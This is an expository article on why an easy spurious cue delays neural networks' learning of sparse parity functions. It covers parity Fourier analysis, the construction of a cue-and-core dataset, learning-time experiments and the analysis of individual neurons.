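# How an easy spurious cue delays the learning of a sparse parity

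## Parity functions and why gradient descent is slow to find them

The parity of a group of bits indicates whether the number of "on" bits is even or odd. Learning a parity from examples is a standard test problem in machine learning theory. The rule is simple to state and a small neural network can represent it, but gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all such networks, takes a long time to find it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have used parities to study a situation common in practice, where the training data contain both a hard rule that always gives the right answer and an easier signal that gives it most of the time. Networks usually learn the easier signal first, and the researchers measure how long this delays learning the hard rule and try to explain the delay.

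### The sparse parity problem

When each bit is written as +1 or -1 instead of 0 or 1, the parity of k bits is their product. For example, the product of +1, -1 and -1 is +1, and flipping any one of the three changes it to -1. The number of bits that a parity depends on, k, is its degree. Programmers know the same function as exclusive-or, or XOR. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb with several switches, any of which toggles the bulb whatever the positions of the others.

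In the sparse parity problem, each example is a string of n random bits, and its label is the parity of k of those bits, where k is much smaller than n. The learner sees the strings and labels but does not know which k bits determine the label.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 ways to choose the three bits. Finding the right choice is computationally difficult, but in principle it takes very little data. A wrong choice matches the label of a random example half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong choice remains is below one in a thousand.

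A case with three input bits, all of them relevant, is small enough to write out in full.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | label x1x2x3 | x1 matches label? | x1x2 matches label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | yes |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | no | no |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | no | yes |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | yes | no |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | yes | yes |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | no | no |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | no | yes |
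| -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | yes | no |

Suppose a learner has discovered that x1 matters and predicts the label from x1 alone. It is right on four of the eight rows, which is no better than chance. Adding a second correct bit does not help, because x1x2 also matches the label on four rows. The same is true of the other single bits and pairs, and only the full product, x1x2x3, does better. This is because a bit times itself is 1, so multiplying x1 by the label leaves x2x3, which is +1 exactly as often as it is -1. Multiplying x1x2 by the label leaves x3, which also averages to zero.

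The correlation between two parity functions is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Any two different parities have zero correlation on uniformly random inputs. In the fifty-bit problem, a guess that contains two of the three correct bits is therefore no more accurate than a guess that contains none, so a learner that checks guesses by their accuracy cannot tell when it is close.

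Most rules are kinder than this. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, works out the majority of three bits, the function that returns whichever value occurs more often:

Maj(x1, x2, x3) = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 - ½x1x2x3

Every function of n bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and each equals the correlation between the function and the parity it multiplies. In the expansion of the majority rule, the ½ in front of x1 means that x1 agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two. A learner that finds one relevant bit of the majority rule is therefore already right three-quarters of the time, and can improve from there. The expansion of a parity has only one term, the parity itself with weight 1, so all its other coefficients are zero.

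### Networks, loss and training

Most of the work on this subject uses a two-layer ReLU network, which computes

h(x) = Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Each hidden neuron i multiplies the input bits by its weights wᵢ, adds up the results and a bias bᵢ, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer uses the weights aᵢ to combine the neurons' outputs into a single number h(x), called the logit. The sign of the logit is the predicted label, and its size is the network's confidence. The number of hidden neurons is the network's width.

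Networks are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-y·h(x))), where y is the true label, though some papers multiply it by a constant. A network that outputs 0 on every example has a loss of about 0.69. The size of the loss's derivative with respect to the network's output, 1/(1 + exp(y·h(x))), scales each example's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 at a logit of zero, about 0.05 for an example that the network classifies correctly with a logit of size 3, and about 0.95 for one that it misclassifies with a logit of the same size. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore contribute little to further learning.

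Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which each weight should move to lower the average loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move. In online training every batch is freshly drawn, so there is no stored set of examples for the network to memorize. With a fixed dataset the network trains on the same examples repeatedly and may fit their labels without finding the parity. In some experiments with fixed datasets, the training error drops to zero early and the error on new examples falls only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Online training avoids this complication, but it ties the number of examples to the number of steps.

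### How long networks take

Gradient descent uses the data only through averages over examples, which makes it what theorists call a statistical query algorithm. Different parities are uncorrelated, so any one noisy average can carry a noticeable signal about only a small fraction of the candidate parities. Identifying the right one therefore takes on the order of n^k queries, and in the worst case these algorithms can do little better than try every subset. This limit does not apply to Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations, because it works on individual examples rather than averages. If the labels have no noise, it recovers the parity from about n examples in about n³ operations.

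Barak, Edelman and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), asked how close ordinary networks come to this limit. They trained fifteen kinds of network online, including two-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000 and single neurons with unusual activation functions, on parities of degree 2, 3 or 4 over 10, 20 or 30 bits. They also varied the loss, the method of setting the starting weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. SGD met a fairly lenient standard in every combination, reaching 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 trials for at least one of four learning rates.

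The number of training steps grew roughly as n to the power αk, where n is the number of input bits, k is the number of bits in the parity, and α is a constant that depends on the architecture. If α were 1, doubling the number of input bits would multiply the training time by 8 for a three-bit parity and by 16 for a four-bit one. This scaling holds for small problems, but Barak and colleagues found that the exponent increases for larger n with a constant learning rate.

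Their main example is the problem with n = 50 and k = 3, for which they show eight training runs. One uses a two-layer ReLU network of only ten neurons, with batches of 32 examples. Another uses a hundred neurons and trains on one example at a time. The rest include a single neuron with a sine activation and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In each run, the loss barely moves for a long stretch and the network does no better than chance. Then the error drops quickly, sometimes in several steps as different neurons learn the relevant bits at different times. Nearly all the architectures in the study behaved like this. Wide networks with polynomial activations were an exception, and improved steadily from the start.

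Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the network makes progress while the loss curve is flat, rather than searching at random until the loss suddenly drops. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million trials no run finished near the start. Runs with the same initial weights but different batches finished at similar times, so the timing depends mostly on the initial weights. Very wide networks did not finish proportionally sooner, as they would if each neuron were an independent random search. Plots of individual weights also showed that those on the relevant bits grew throughout the flat stretch, and that the loss began to fall only once they had outgrown all the others.

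This hidden growth comes from a small difference in the gradient. If a neuron's weights all start at +1, it is active when most of the input bits are +1. While the network's output is still zero, the gradient on weight i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ, counting only the examples on which the neuron is active. The product y·xᵢ is the parity of the other k-1 relevant bits if bit i is one of the k relevant bits, and a parity of k+1 bits if it is not. The gradient on each weight is therefore, up to a constant factor, a Fourier coefficient of the majority function, of order k-1 for relevant bits and k+1 for irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these two coefficients the Fourier gap.

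With five input bits and a two-bit parity, the push is 3/16 on each relevant weight and -1/16 on each irrelevant one, so the two are easy to tell apart. But these numbers shrink quickly as the input and the parity get larger. With 51 input bits, the push on a relevant weight is about 0.056 for a two-bit parity and about 0.0011 for a four-bit parity, which is 49 times smaller. Detecting the weaker push takes about 2,400 times as much data, because the noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples. For a k-bit parity on n input bits, the gap between the two pushes shrinks like n^(-(k-1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly like n^(k-1).

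This explains why each extra bit makes a parity so much harder to learn, though the proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes an even degree, starting weights of +1 or -1, and batches of order n^k examples. For odd degrees, such as the three-bit example, the relevant coefficients of the majority function are zero by symmetry, and the neurons' biases have to break that symmetry. In the experiments, SGD also succeeded with other starting weights and with batches of a single example.

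### An easier signal in the same data

In a sparse parity problem, the parity is the only thing to learn. Real training data usually contain other features that predict the label. Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The bird determines the label in every picture, but most of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of woodland, so the background also predicts the label most of the time. A stretch of blue may be easier for the network to detect than the shape of a bill. If the network relies on the background, it will misclassify a gull in a car park.

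The bird is the core feature, the function of the input that gives the label on every example. The background is a spurious cue, a simpler function that agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) draw the same distinction in *Complexity Matters* and name Waterbirds, a standard benchmark built on this pairing, as one of the image datasets that their task resembles. They also point out that such datasets are put together ad hoc, and that nobody can say precisely how much simpler the spurious cue is than the core feature.

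For the reasons above, gradient descent learns a parity of few bits more easily than a parity of many. An experimenter can therefore control how hard the cue and the target are to learn by choosing the number of bits in each, and can control how well the cue predicts the label by choosing how often the two disagree. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, still uses parities for these reasons to compare Transformers with simpler networks.

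Earlier studies of image classifiers, which Qiu and colleagues take as their starting point, found that networks eventually represent the core feature, provided the cue is not perfect. That leaves open whether a cue that is right most of the time makes the network find the parity later than it would have without the cue, and why. A cue made from other bits carries no information about which bits belong to the core parity, so the network might learn the cue first and then find the parity on the usual schedule. But the cue could also cause a delay, because a network that already predicts most labels correctly has fewer errors left to learn from, and the slow growth of the relevant weights depends on those errors.

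## How the task is built and how learning is measured

### Earlier definitions of a simple feature

Measuring how an easy cue affects the learning of a hard rule requires a definition of "easy". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Their inputs are lists of numbers, usually fifty, and each number is enough on its own to predict the label. For the easiest number, positive examples fall between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between -1 and -0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For the harder ones, called slabs, the two classes alternate along the line, so five stretches need four thresholds and seven need six.

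Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on one linear feature and many slabs relied on the linear feature alone, even when added noise limited its accuracy to 95% while the slabs remained perfectly accurate. Counting linear pieces ranks features but does not estimate how long gradient descent takes to learn each one. The experiments used only five and seven slabs, which networks learn quickly.

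Qiu and colleagues also list several theoretical models that reduce the core feature and the cue to one bit each and then add noise. In these models, the less noisy bit counts as the simpler feature. A network can read either bit directly from the input, so it doesn't have to discover a difficult rule.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) contains the closest forerunner of the parity tasks. It defines a feature's difficulty as the complexity of the smallest network that can extract it. Each input has 32 bits. The first sixteen carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other sixteen carry the XOR of two bits, which needs a hidden layer. To make an example, Hermann and Lampinen choose a label, flip it independently for each half with a set probability, and draw sixteen random bits for each half so that its feature matches the result.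 They kept the XOR feature's rate of matching the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's rate from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

This task has two levels of difficulty. It has no core feature in the strict sense, because the XOR gives the wrong label on a tenth of the examples. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies resorted to partly artificial images because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. For example, Shah and colleagues built a dataset that places a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck.

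Qiu and colleagues chose Boolean functions, which take a string of +1s and -1s and return +1 or -1. They measure the complexity of a feature by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. For parities, this time depends on the degree. The core feature and the cue can both be nonlinear, and other Boolean functions can replace the parities without changing the rest of the design.

In 2023 Qiu and colleagues presented the dataset in a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on the mathematics of machine learning. They reported in the abstract that the cue slows the learning of the core feature and that the network retains the cue afterwards. They published the full paper at ICML in 2024, under a slightly shorter title. In its abstract, they added that separate groups of neurons learn the two features and that the two learning phases can overlap.

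### The data distribution

An input has n bits in three separate groups. The core group has c bits, the cue group has s bits, and the remaining u = n - c - s bits are irrelevant. The core function f_c depends only on the core group, and the cue function f_s depends only on the cue group. In the parity version, each function is the product of the bits in its group. The label always equals f_c. Each group occupies the same positions in every example, but the learner is not given these positions.

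Qiu and colleagues define two uniform distributions over these strings, "same" over those where f_c and f_s agree and "different" over those where they disagree. A training example comes from "same" with probability λ and from "different" with probability 1-λ. We need only consider λ of at least 0.5, because reversing the sign of a cue that disagreed with the label more than half the time would make it a useful cue.

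For parities there is an equivalent recipe. Toss a fair coin for every bit except one of the cue bits, and work out the label from the core bits. Then set the last cue bit so that the cue equals the label with probability λ and its opposite otherwise. Since two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, the probability of any particular string x is

P(x) = 2⁻ⁿ · [1 + (2λ-1) · f_c(x) · f_s(x)]

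The product f_c(x)·f_s(x) is +1 when f_c and f_s agree on x and -1 when they disagree. At λ = 0.9, each string on which they agree is therefore nine times as likely as each string on which they disagree.

Qiu and colleagues prove three properties of this distribution that simplify the later analysis. The first is that it equals a mixture in which a fraction 2(1-λ) of the data is uniformly random and the remaining 2λ-1 consists of examples on which the core feature and the cue agree. The two agree on half of all strings and disagree on the other half, so an equal blend of agreeing and disagreeing examples is uniform. At λ = 0.9, the 10% of examples that disagree combine with 10% that agree to make up the uniform 20%, and the other 80% all agree. The training data thus contain an ordinary sparse parity problem, mixed with extra examples on which the core feature and the cue agree. Only the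 minority of examples on which they disagree are evidence that the cue is not the rule.

The second property is that adding the cue creates one new signal and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. The cue agrees with the label on a fraction λ of examples and disagrees on the rest, so its correlation with the label is 2λ-1, or 0.8 when λ = 0.9. The core parity has correlation 1. Every other parity has correlation zero, including parities of some of the core bits, some of the cue bits, or a mixture of both.

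This also means that the cue barely affects how much data the problem requires in principle. For a learner that tests every candidate parity in turn, only the cue becomes harder to rule out. At λ = 0.9 the cue disagrees with the label on a tenth of the examples, so the chance that it matches the label on a hundred examples in a row is below one in thirty thousand. Since the data contain enough information to rule the cue out early, a long delay in training has to come from the way gradient descent uses the data.

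The third property is that the core bits and the cue bits are each uniformly random on their own, so changing λ does not change how often any pattern of core bits appears. The data in a run at λ = 0.9 differ from the data in a run at λ = 0.5 only in the link between the core bits and the cue bits. A learner could in theory detect this link without labels, since the product of all c + s core and cue bits averages 2λ-1 instead of zero, but this product is a parity of even higher degree than the core.

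### A worked example

Take a three-bit core parity x1x2x3, a one-bit cue x4, no irrelevant bits, and λ = 0.9. There are sixteen possible strings.

| Label x1x2x3 | Cue x4 | Number of strings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| +1 | -1 | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| -1 | +1 | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| -1 | -1 | 4 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |

Each of the eight agreeing strings has probability 0.1125, for a total of 0.9, and each of the eight disagreeing strings has probability 0.0125, for a total of 0.1. The mixture formula gives the same numbers, since the uniform part contributes 0.2/16 = 0.0125 to every string and the agreeing part adds 0.8/8 = 0.1 to each agreeing string. Each setting of the three core bits appears once with each value of x4, so its total probability is 0.1125 + 0.0125 = 1/8, as it would be if the bits were fair coins.

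A network that predicts x4 and has learned nothing about the core parity is still right on 90% of the training data, because x4 agrees with the parity on 90% of the training strings. On uniformly random strings, the two agree half the time, so the network's accuracy is 50%.

Suppose this network also learns to use x1 and x2. Without x3, these bits add no information about the label beyond what x4 provides, so no rule based on x1, x2 and x4 can exceed 90% accuracy. The cue has raised the plateau from 50% to 90% accuracy, but the network still needs all three core bits to do better.

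### Core correlation, decoded correlation and learning time

Training accuracy is a poor measure of progress on such data, because a network can score 90% without learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues instead test the network on uniformly random strings. Core correlation is the average of f_c(x) · sign(h(x)) over these strings, where h(x) is the network's logit. It equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect network. Replacing f_c with f_s gives the cue correlation.

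Both scores can be calculated from the network's accuracy A on strings where the core feature and the cue agree, and its accuracy B on strings where they disagree. Core correlation is A + B - 1, cue correlation is A - B, and training accuracy is λA + (1-λ)B.

| State of the network | A | B | Training accuracy at λ = 0.9 | Core correlation | Cue correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
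| Follows the cue | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Is right on half of the minority examples | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has almost learned the core parity | 100% | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Once the network classifies all the agreeing strings correctly, core correlation equals its accuracy on minority examples. This makes it easier to compare results with studies of image classifiers, which often report accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

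Core correlation uses only the sign of the output, so it does not reflect a growing core signal that is still too weak to change any predictions. It also cannot show whether a network that now follows the core parity still detects the cue. The two features give opposite answers on half of the random strings, so the core and cue correlations cannot add up to more than 1. As core correlation approaches 1, cue correlation has to fall towards zero, even if the neurons that detect the cue are intact but outweighed by the core signal.

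Decoded correlation addresses both problems. At the end of each epoch, Qiu and colleagues freeze the hidden layer and record its activity on up to 2,000 examples from a balanced validation set, in which the cue is right only half the time. They use logistic regression to fit a new last layer to these recordings, with the core feature as the target, and score it on up to 2,000 other examples. This gives the decoded core correlation, and a second fit with the cue as the target gives the decoded cue correlation. If a network has a core correlation of zero but a high decoded core correlation, its hidden layer represents the parity but its own last layer gives the cue more weight.

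A high decoded score shows that the information is available to a linear readout, though the network may not be using it. The hidden layer may have made progress even when the score is low, because weights on the core bits may grow for some time before the neurons' outputs can be combined linearly into a parity. The score should also be compared with that of an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen could decode their easy feature from a network with random weights with about 75% accuracy, or 0.5 on the correlation scale, but could not decode the XOR feature above chance. A moderate decoded score is therefore weak evidence of learning for a one-bit cue, but much stronger evidence for a parity of several bits.

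For the timing experiments, Qiu and colleagues count the epochs until core correlation reaches 0.95, which is 97.5% accuracy on random strings. In online training, an epoch is a block of 10,000 fresh examples, or about 156 steps with their usual batch size of 64. This count makes runs easy to compare, but it does not distinguish a long wait followed by a quick rise from an early start followed by a slow climb. It is also undefined for a run that never reaches the threshold. This is a minor problem in online training, but on fixed datasets many of their parity runs settled at a low core correlation.

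### Variants and conflicting notation

Later studies have changed the functions, symbols and measures. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) keeps a parity for both features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which compares two optimizers, pairs a one-bit cue with a staircase function, which is +1 when x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... is at least zero. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the smallest case, a two-bit parity with a one-bit cue.

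| Study | Core feature | Cue | Symbol for cue strength | Agreement rate | Training data | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | parity of c bits, or a staircase | parity of s bits (one bit if s = 1), or a shorter staircase | λ, the fraction that agrees | varied, often 0.9 | mostly online | core and decoded correlation |
| Barsbey and colleagues | parity of C bits | parity of S bits | ρ, the fraction that disagrees | 0.9 in training, 0.5 in testing | 10,000 fixed examples | accuracy on balanced test data |
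| *The Rich and the Simple* | staircase of 8 bits | one bit | λ, the fraction that agrees | 0.9 | 10,000 fixed examples | test accuracy and decoded correlation |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | two-bit parity, -x1x2 | one bit, x3 | λ, the fraction that disagrees | 0.9 in one simulation, approaching 1 in the proof | online | accuracy on agreeing and disagreeing examples |

The main source of confusion is the symbol λ, which the papers define differently. A value of 0.9 in Qiu and colleagues' notation describes the same data as 0.1 in LaBonte and Muthukumar's, where a lower λ means a stronger cue. Several of the papers also call λ the "correlation strength", but when λ is the agreement rate, the correlation in the usual sense is 2λ-1, so an agreement rate of 0.5 is a correlation of zero. The minus sign in LaBonte and Muthukumar's label only swaps the names of the two classes.

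The measures are easier to reconcile. Doubling Barsbey and colleagues' accuracy on balanced data and subtracting one gives core correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar's two accuracies are A and B in the formulas above.

A parity is +1 on exactly half of all strings, but the staircase variant with an even number of bits is +1 more often, because ties count as +1. With eight bits, it is +1 on about 64% of strings, so a network that always answers +1 would have a core correlation of about 0.27, instead of the zero it would have on a parity. The cue bit also has to be +1 on about 61% of the training examples to agree with the label 90% of the time.

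### What separate bits imply

In every variant in the table, the core feature and the cue use different bits, so finding the cue hardly narrows the search for the core bits. With fifty input bits, a three-bit core and a one-bit cue, a learner that knew the core and cue shared no bits could rule out the triples containing the cue bit, but 18,424 of the 19,600 possible triples would remain.

A cue that overlapped with the core parity would change the problem. Suppose the core parity is x1x2x3 and the cue is x1x2. The cue can agree with the label 90% of the time only if x3 is +1 on 90% of the examples, so the core bits would no longer be uniformly random. Finding the cue would also give the network two of the three core bits, which could speed up the learning of the core feature.

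Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not separate the two features so cleanly. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, negation words are a cue for contradiction. But they are also part of what the sentences mean, so removing one can change the correct label. In the parity task, by contrast, changing the cue bits does not affect the label. The cue can affect the learning of the parity only because one network, with shared neurons and a single output, processes both groups of bits.

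## Experiments that time the learning of the parity

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the cue delays the parity by training the same small network many times and changing only the cue. The network has two layers, 100 hidden neurons, and about 2,200 weights and biases. It starts from the default random weights in the PyTorch library and trains by SGD on batches of 64 examples. The learning rate is 0.0001 and the momentum is 0.5, so each step also carries over half of the previous one. Learning time is again the number of epochs until core correlation reaches 0.95.

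### Isolating the effect of the cue

The baseline is a run with λ = 0.5. At that rate the cue bits carry no information about the label, so the task is an ordinary parity problem with some extra irrelevant bits. The delay is the extra time a run with a higher λ takes to learn the parity.

Qiu and colleagues kept the input at 20 bits when they varied the degree of the cue. In the parity runs that they illustrate most often, ten bits belong to the core parity, four belong to the cue, and six are irrelevant. A one-bit cue would leave nine irrelevant bits. Without a cue, the problem in both cases is to find the same ten bits among twenty, so one baseline works for every cue. If each longer cue had also lengthened the input, the extra length alone would have made the core parity harder to find.

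Raising λ leaves the core bits uniformly random and the labels free of errors. The starting weights differ from run to run, but they are drawn from the same distribution regardless of the cue, and two of the main charts use 30 runs per bar. A consistent difference from the baseline must therefore come from the correlation between the cue and the label. Experiments on photographs can rarely isolate the cause this well, because a researcher who collects more pictures of waterbirds on land may also change the species, the lighting or the size of the bird in the frame.

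The design gives less evidence about the size of the delay in other settings. Qiu and colleagues report similar behavior in deeper networks, but the main timing results come from one width and one learning rate. A different learning rate would change the epoch counts with and without the cue, perhaps not by the same factor. Retuning the learning rate for each λ might therefore give a shorter delay than keeping it at 0.0001.

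### Simpler cues cause longer delays

With the agreement rate held constant, networks took longer to learn the core parity when the cue had fewer bits. This implies that the cue keeps interfering after the network has learned it. If the network only had to learn the cue and then the parity, a cue with fewer bits would shorten the total time, because it takes less time to learn.

Qiu and colleagues describe the relation between the cue's degree and the learning time as "concave U-shaped", which probably means an arch. Their chart places the baseline at the left, labeled as a cue of degree zero, so the bars rise from the baseline to the simple cues and then fall as the cue's degree approaches that of the core parity. They published the times as bar charts without listing the epoch counts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and the charts can't reliably support a claim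 such as "a one-bit cue triples the learning time".

Even a cue almost as complex as the core parity delayed learning, which Qiu and colleagues call remarkable. Such a cue takes a long time to learn and predicts the label less reliably than the core parity, so one might expect the network to learn the two at about the same time, or to learn the core parity first and ignore the cue. The result suggests that a cue does not have to be trivial to do harm. This matters for benchmark design because most popular image datasets pair a difficult core feature with a very easy cue, and so test only one end of the range of cue complexity.

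### Higher agreement rates have little effect until about 0.8

The agreement rate λ affects learning time less evenly. Qiu and colleagues found that learning time changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. For parities, they report much slower convergence when λ is above 0.9. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core parity perfectly.

The following table sets these findings beside the number of minority examples that the network receives, which follows from the batch and epoch sizes.

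| Agreement rate λ | Accuracy from the cue alone | Minority examples per epoch | Average per batch of 64 | Reported effect on learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5,000 | 32 | baseline |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2,000 | 12.8 | little change up to about here |
| 0.9 | 90% | 1,000 | 6.4 | much slower convergence above this rate |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 | 0.64 | very slow, but the network learns the parity |

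At λ = 0.99, about 53% of batches contain no minority example, so a network that follows the cue makes no mistakes on them. When the network goes from following the cue to a core correlation of 0.95, its training accuracy rises only from 99% to about 99.95%.

Qiu and colleagues call the start of the steep rise a threshold, and suggest that it reflects both the relative strength of the two features' gradients and the difficulty of unlearning a strong cue. But a smooth relation could produce a similar chart. If learning time were inversely proportional to the share of minority examples, it would be 2.5 times the baseline at λ = 0.8, 5 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. On a chart tall enough to show the 50-fold increase, the 2.5-fold increase would look small. Qiu and colleagues did not fit a formula to their times, and their description is consistent with both a threshold and a smooth curve.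 Measurements at many values of λ, plotted on a logarithmic scale, would help to distinguish a true threshold from a curve that steepens steadily.

After the sudden rise in core correlation that ends the flat stretch, the network converges much more slowly when λ exceeds 0.9 than at lower agreement rates. The cue therefore delays the first appearance of the parity in the predictions and also slows the remaining climb, during which the network has to correct its answers on the minority examples it still gets wrong.

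### Averages hide large differences between runs

Runs with the same settings can finish at very different times. Qiu and colleagues found the largest spread when the agreement rate and the degree of the cue were both high. A likely reason is that a complex cue and the core parity are about equally hard to find, so the starting weights may determine which the network learns first. The delay would be long if it learned a strong cue first and short if it learned the core parity first. Staircase functions gave consistent results from run to run.

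This spread makes an average learning curve hard to interpret. Suppose 15 of 30 networks have learned the parity by epoch 200 and the other 15 still follow the cue. Their average core correlation is about 0.5, which suggests that the networks have half learned the rule, but each network's own correlation is close to 0 or 1. If the runs jump at different times, the average also rises gradually even though each run rises suddenly. Qiu and colleagues guard against this misreading by plotting a single run below each set of averaged curves.

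Average times have the same weakness. If 20 runs finish at epoch 100 and 10 finish at epoch 700, the mean is 300, although no run finishes near epoch 300. The median is 100, which hides the slow third. The share of runs finished by each epoch would show both groups.

Thirty runs are enough to establish a large effect despite the spread in learning times. If the standard deviation of the times is half the mean, the average of 30 runs has a margin of error of roughly 18%. That is small enough to detect a doubling of the learning time, but not a 10% difference between two neighboring cue degrees, so the exact shape of the arch is less certain than the contrast between very simple cues and none. The finding about cues nearly as complex as the core is also somewhat uncertain, because those cues produce the most variable runs.

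### With fixed datasets, many networks never learn the parity

Online training gives a slow network as many new examples as it needs. Qiu and colleagues also trained on fixed sets, with 20,000 examples when they varied the degree of the cue and 40,000 when they varied the agreement rate. When they varied the degree, many runs settled at a low core correlation, and the starting weights largely determined which ones. When they varied the agreement rate, rates above 0.9 markedly reduced the final performance.

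These sets are small compared with the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits, but far larger than a learner that tested every parity in turn would need. At λ = 0.9, a set of 20,000 includes about 2,000 minority examples. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a cue increases the number of examples the network needs to learn the core feature.

A network trained on a fixed set may fail by memorizing the minority examples one by one, which leaves few errors to drive further change. It may also keep misclassifying many of them without finding a rule that covers them. A low core correlation is consistent with either failure. A flat curve doesn't prove that the failure is permanent, because grokking could still follow, but stopping training when the curves level off would leave a network that mostly follows the cue.

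Barsbey and colleagues provide a clearer case of memorization with the same kind of data. They trained a larger network, with three hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 10,000 examples at an agreement rate of 0.9 until it classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy on balanced test data ranged from 55.3% to 85.7%, depending on the learning rate, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.75. These accuracies correspond to core correlations of about 0.11 and 0.71. At the lowest accuracy, the network had learned almost nothing of the parity that produced the labels, although it labeled every training example correctly, including about a thousand on which the cue was wrong. Even the highest correlation is well below the 0.95 that Qiu and colleagues require.

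This experiment gives only limited evidence that the cue hinders learning, for two reasons. Barsbey and colleagues trained with the cue at a single agreement rate, so the results do not show how well the same network would have done on 10,000 examples without it. A network can fail to learn a high-degree parity from a small dataset even without a cue. They also stopped training once the network had fitted the data, so it had no time to grok.

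### Later measurements of the delay

Neither of the two 2025 studies that reuse the dataset measures how the time to learn the parity depends on the degree of the cue or the agreement rate, so the evidence for both relations still comes from the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues follow training for 15,000 steps at a low learning rate and 3,500 at a high one, but they chart how strongly each group of bits influences the predictions and do not record when the network learns the parity. *The Rich and the Simple* does not use a parity as its core feature.

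The simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar come closer to a second measurement, though on a much easier core feature. They trained a network of ten neurons on a two-bit parity with a one-bit cue, using 100 input bits, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 fresh examples. They also ran the same network without a cue for comparison. When minority examples were common enough, several neurons began to learn the parity around step 500. With an agreement rate of 0.9, the cue remained dominant throughout the charted run, and the parity signal stayed very weak.

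This agrees with the finding that stronger cues hold the parity back, but the two sets of times are not comparable. Five hundred steps with batches of 5,000 use 2.5 million examples, as many as 250 epochs in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, but include only as many weight updates as just over three of those epochs. LaBonte and Muthukumar also track the size of the weights that point towards the parity, which can start to grow well before core correlation reaches 0.95. They derive a formula for when the parity overtakes the cue in a single idealized neuron, but only for the two-bit case. Experiments have measured the delay for parities of higher degree, but there is no comparable formula to test those measurements against.

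## What individual neurons and probes show during training

After a network learns the cue, the neurons that respond to it could shift their weights to the core bits, or other neurons could learn the core parity while the cue neurons stay the same. Both end in the same predictions, so measuring learning times is not enough to tell which occurred. Qiu and colleagues therefore recorded the weights of individual hidden neurons throughout training, using a ten-bit core parity, a four-bit cue and an agreement rate of 0.9.

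### Different neurons learn the cue and the core parity

Qiu and colleagues plot each neuron's weights during training, with one curve per input bit. In some neurons, the weights on the four cue bits grow sharply near the start, when the network learns the cue, and remain the largest for the rest of the run. In others, the cue weights never spike, and the weights on the ten core bits gradually outgrow the rest. Almost all of the neurons that specialize in the cue continue to do so, so the network learns the core parity mainly with other neurons.

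A network of this size has room for both features. Qiu and colleagues show that k+1 ReLU neurons are enough to compute a parity of k bits if they all give those bits equal weight, ignore the other bits, and differ only in their biases. For two bits, three neurons will do:

x1x2 = max(0, x1+x2+3) - 4·max(0, x1+x2+1) + 8·max(0, x1+x2-1)

When both bits are +1, the neurons output 5, 3 and 1, and the weighted sum is 5 - 12 + 8 = 1. When one bit is -1, they output 3, 1 and 0, which gives -1. When both are -1, they output 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1. By this count, the four-bit cue needs five of the hundred neurons and the ten-bit core parity needs eleven. Qiu and colleagues suggest that in a much smaller network, the cue neurons could take up so much of the capacity that the network never learns the core parity.

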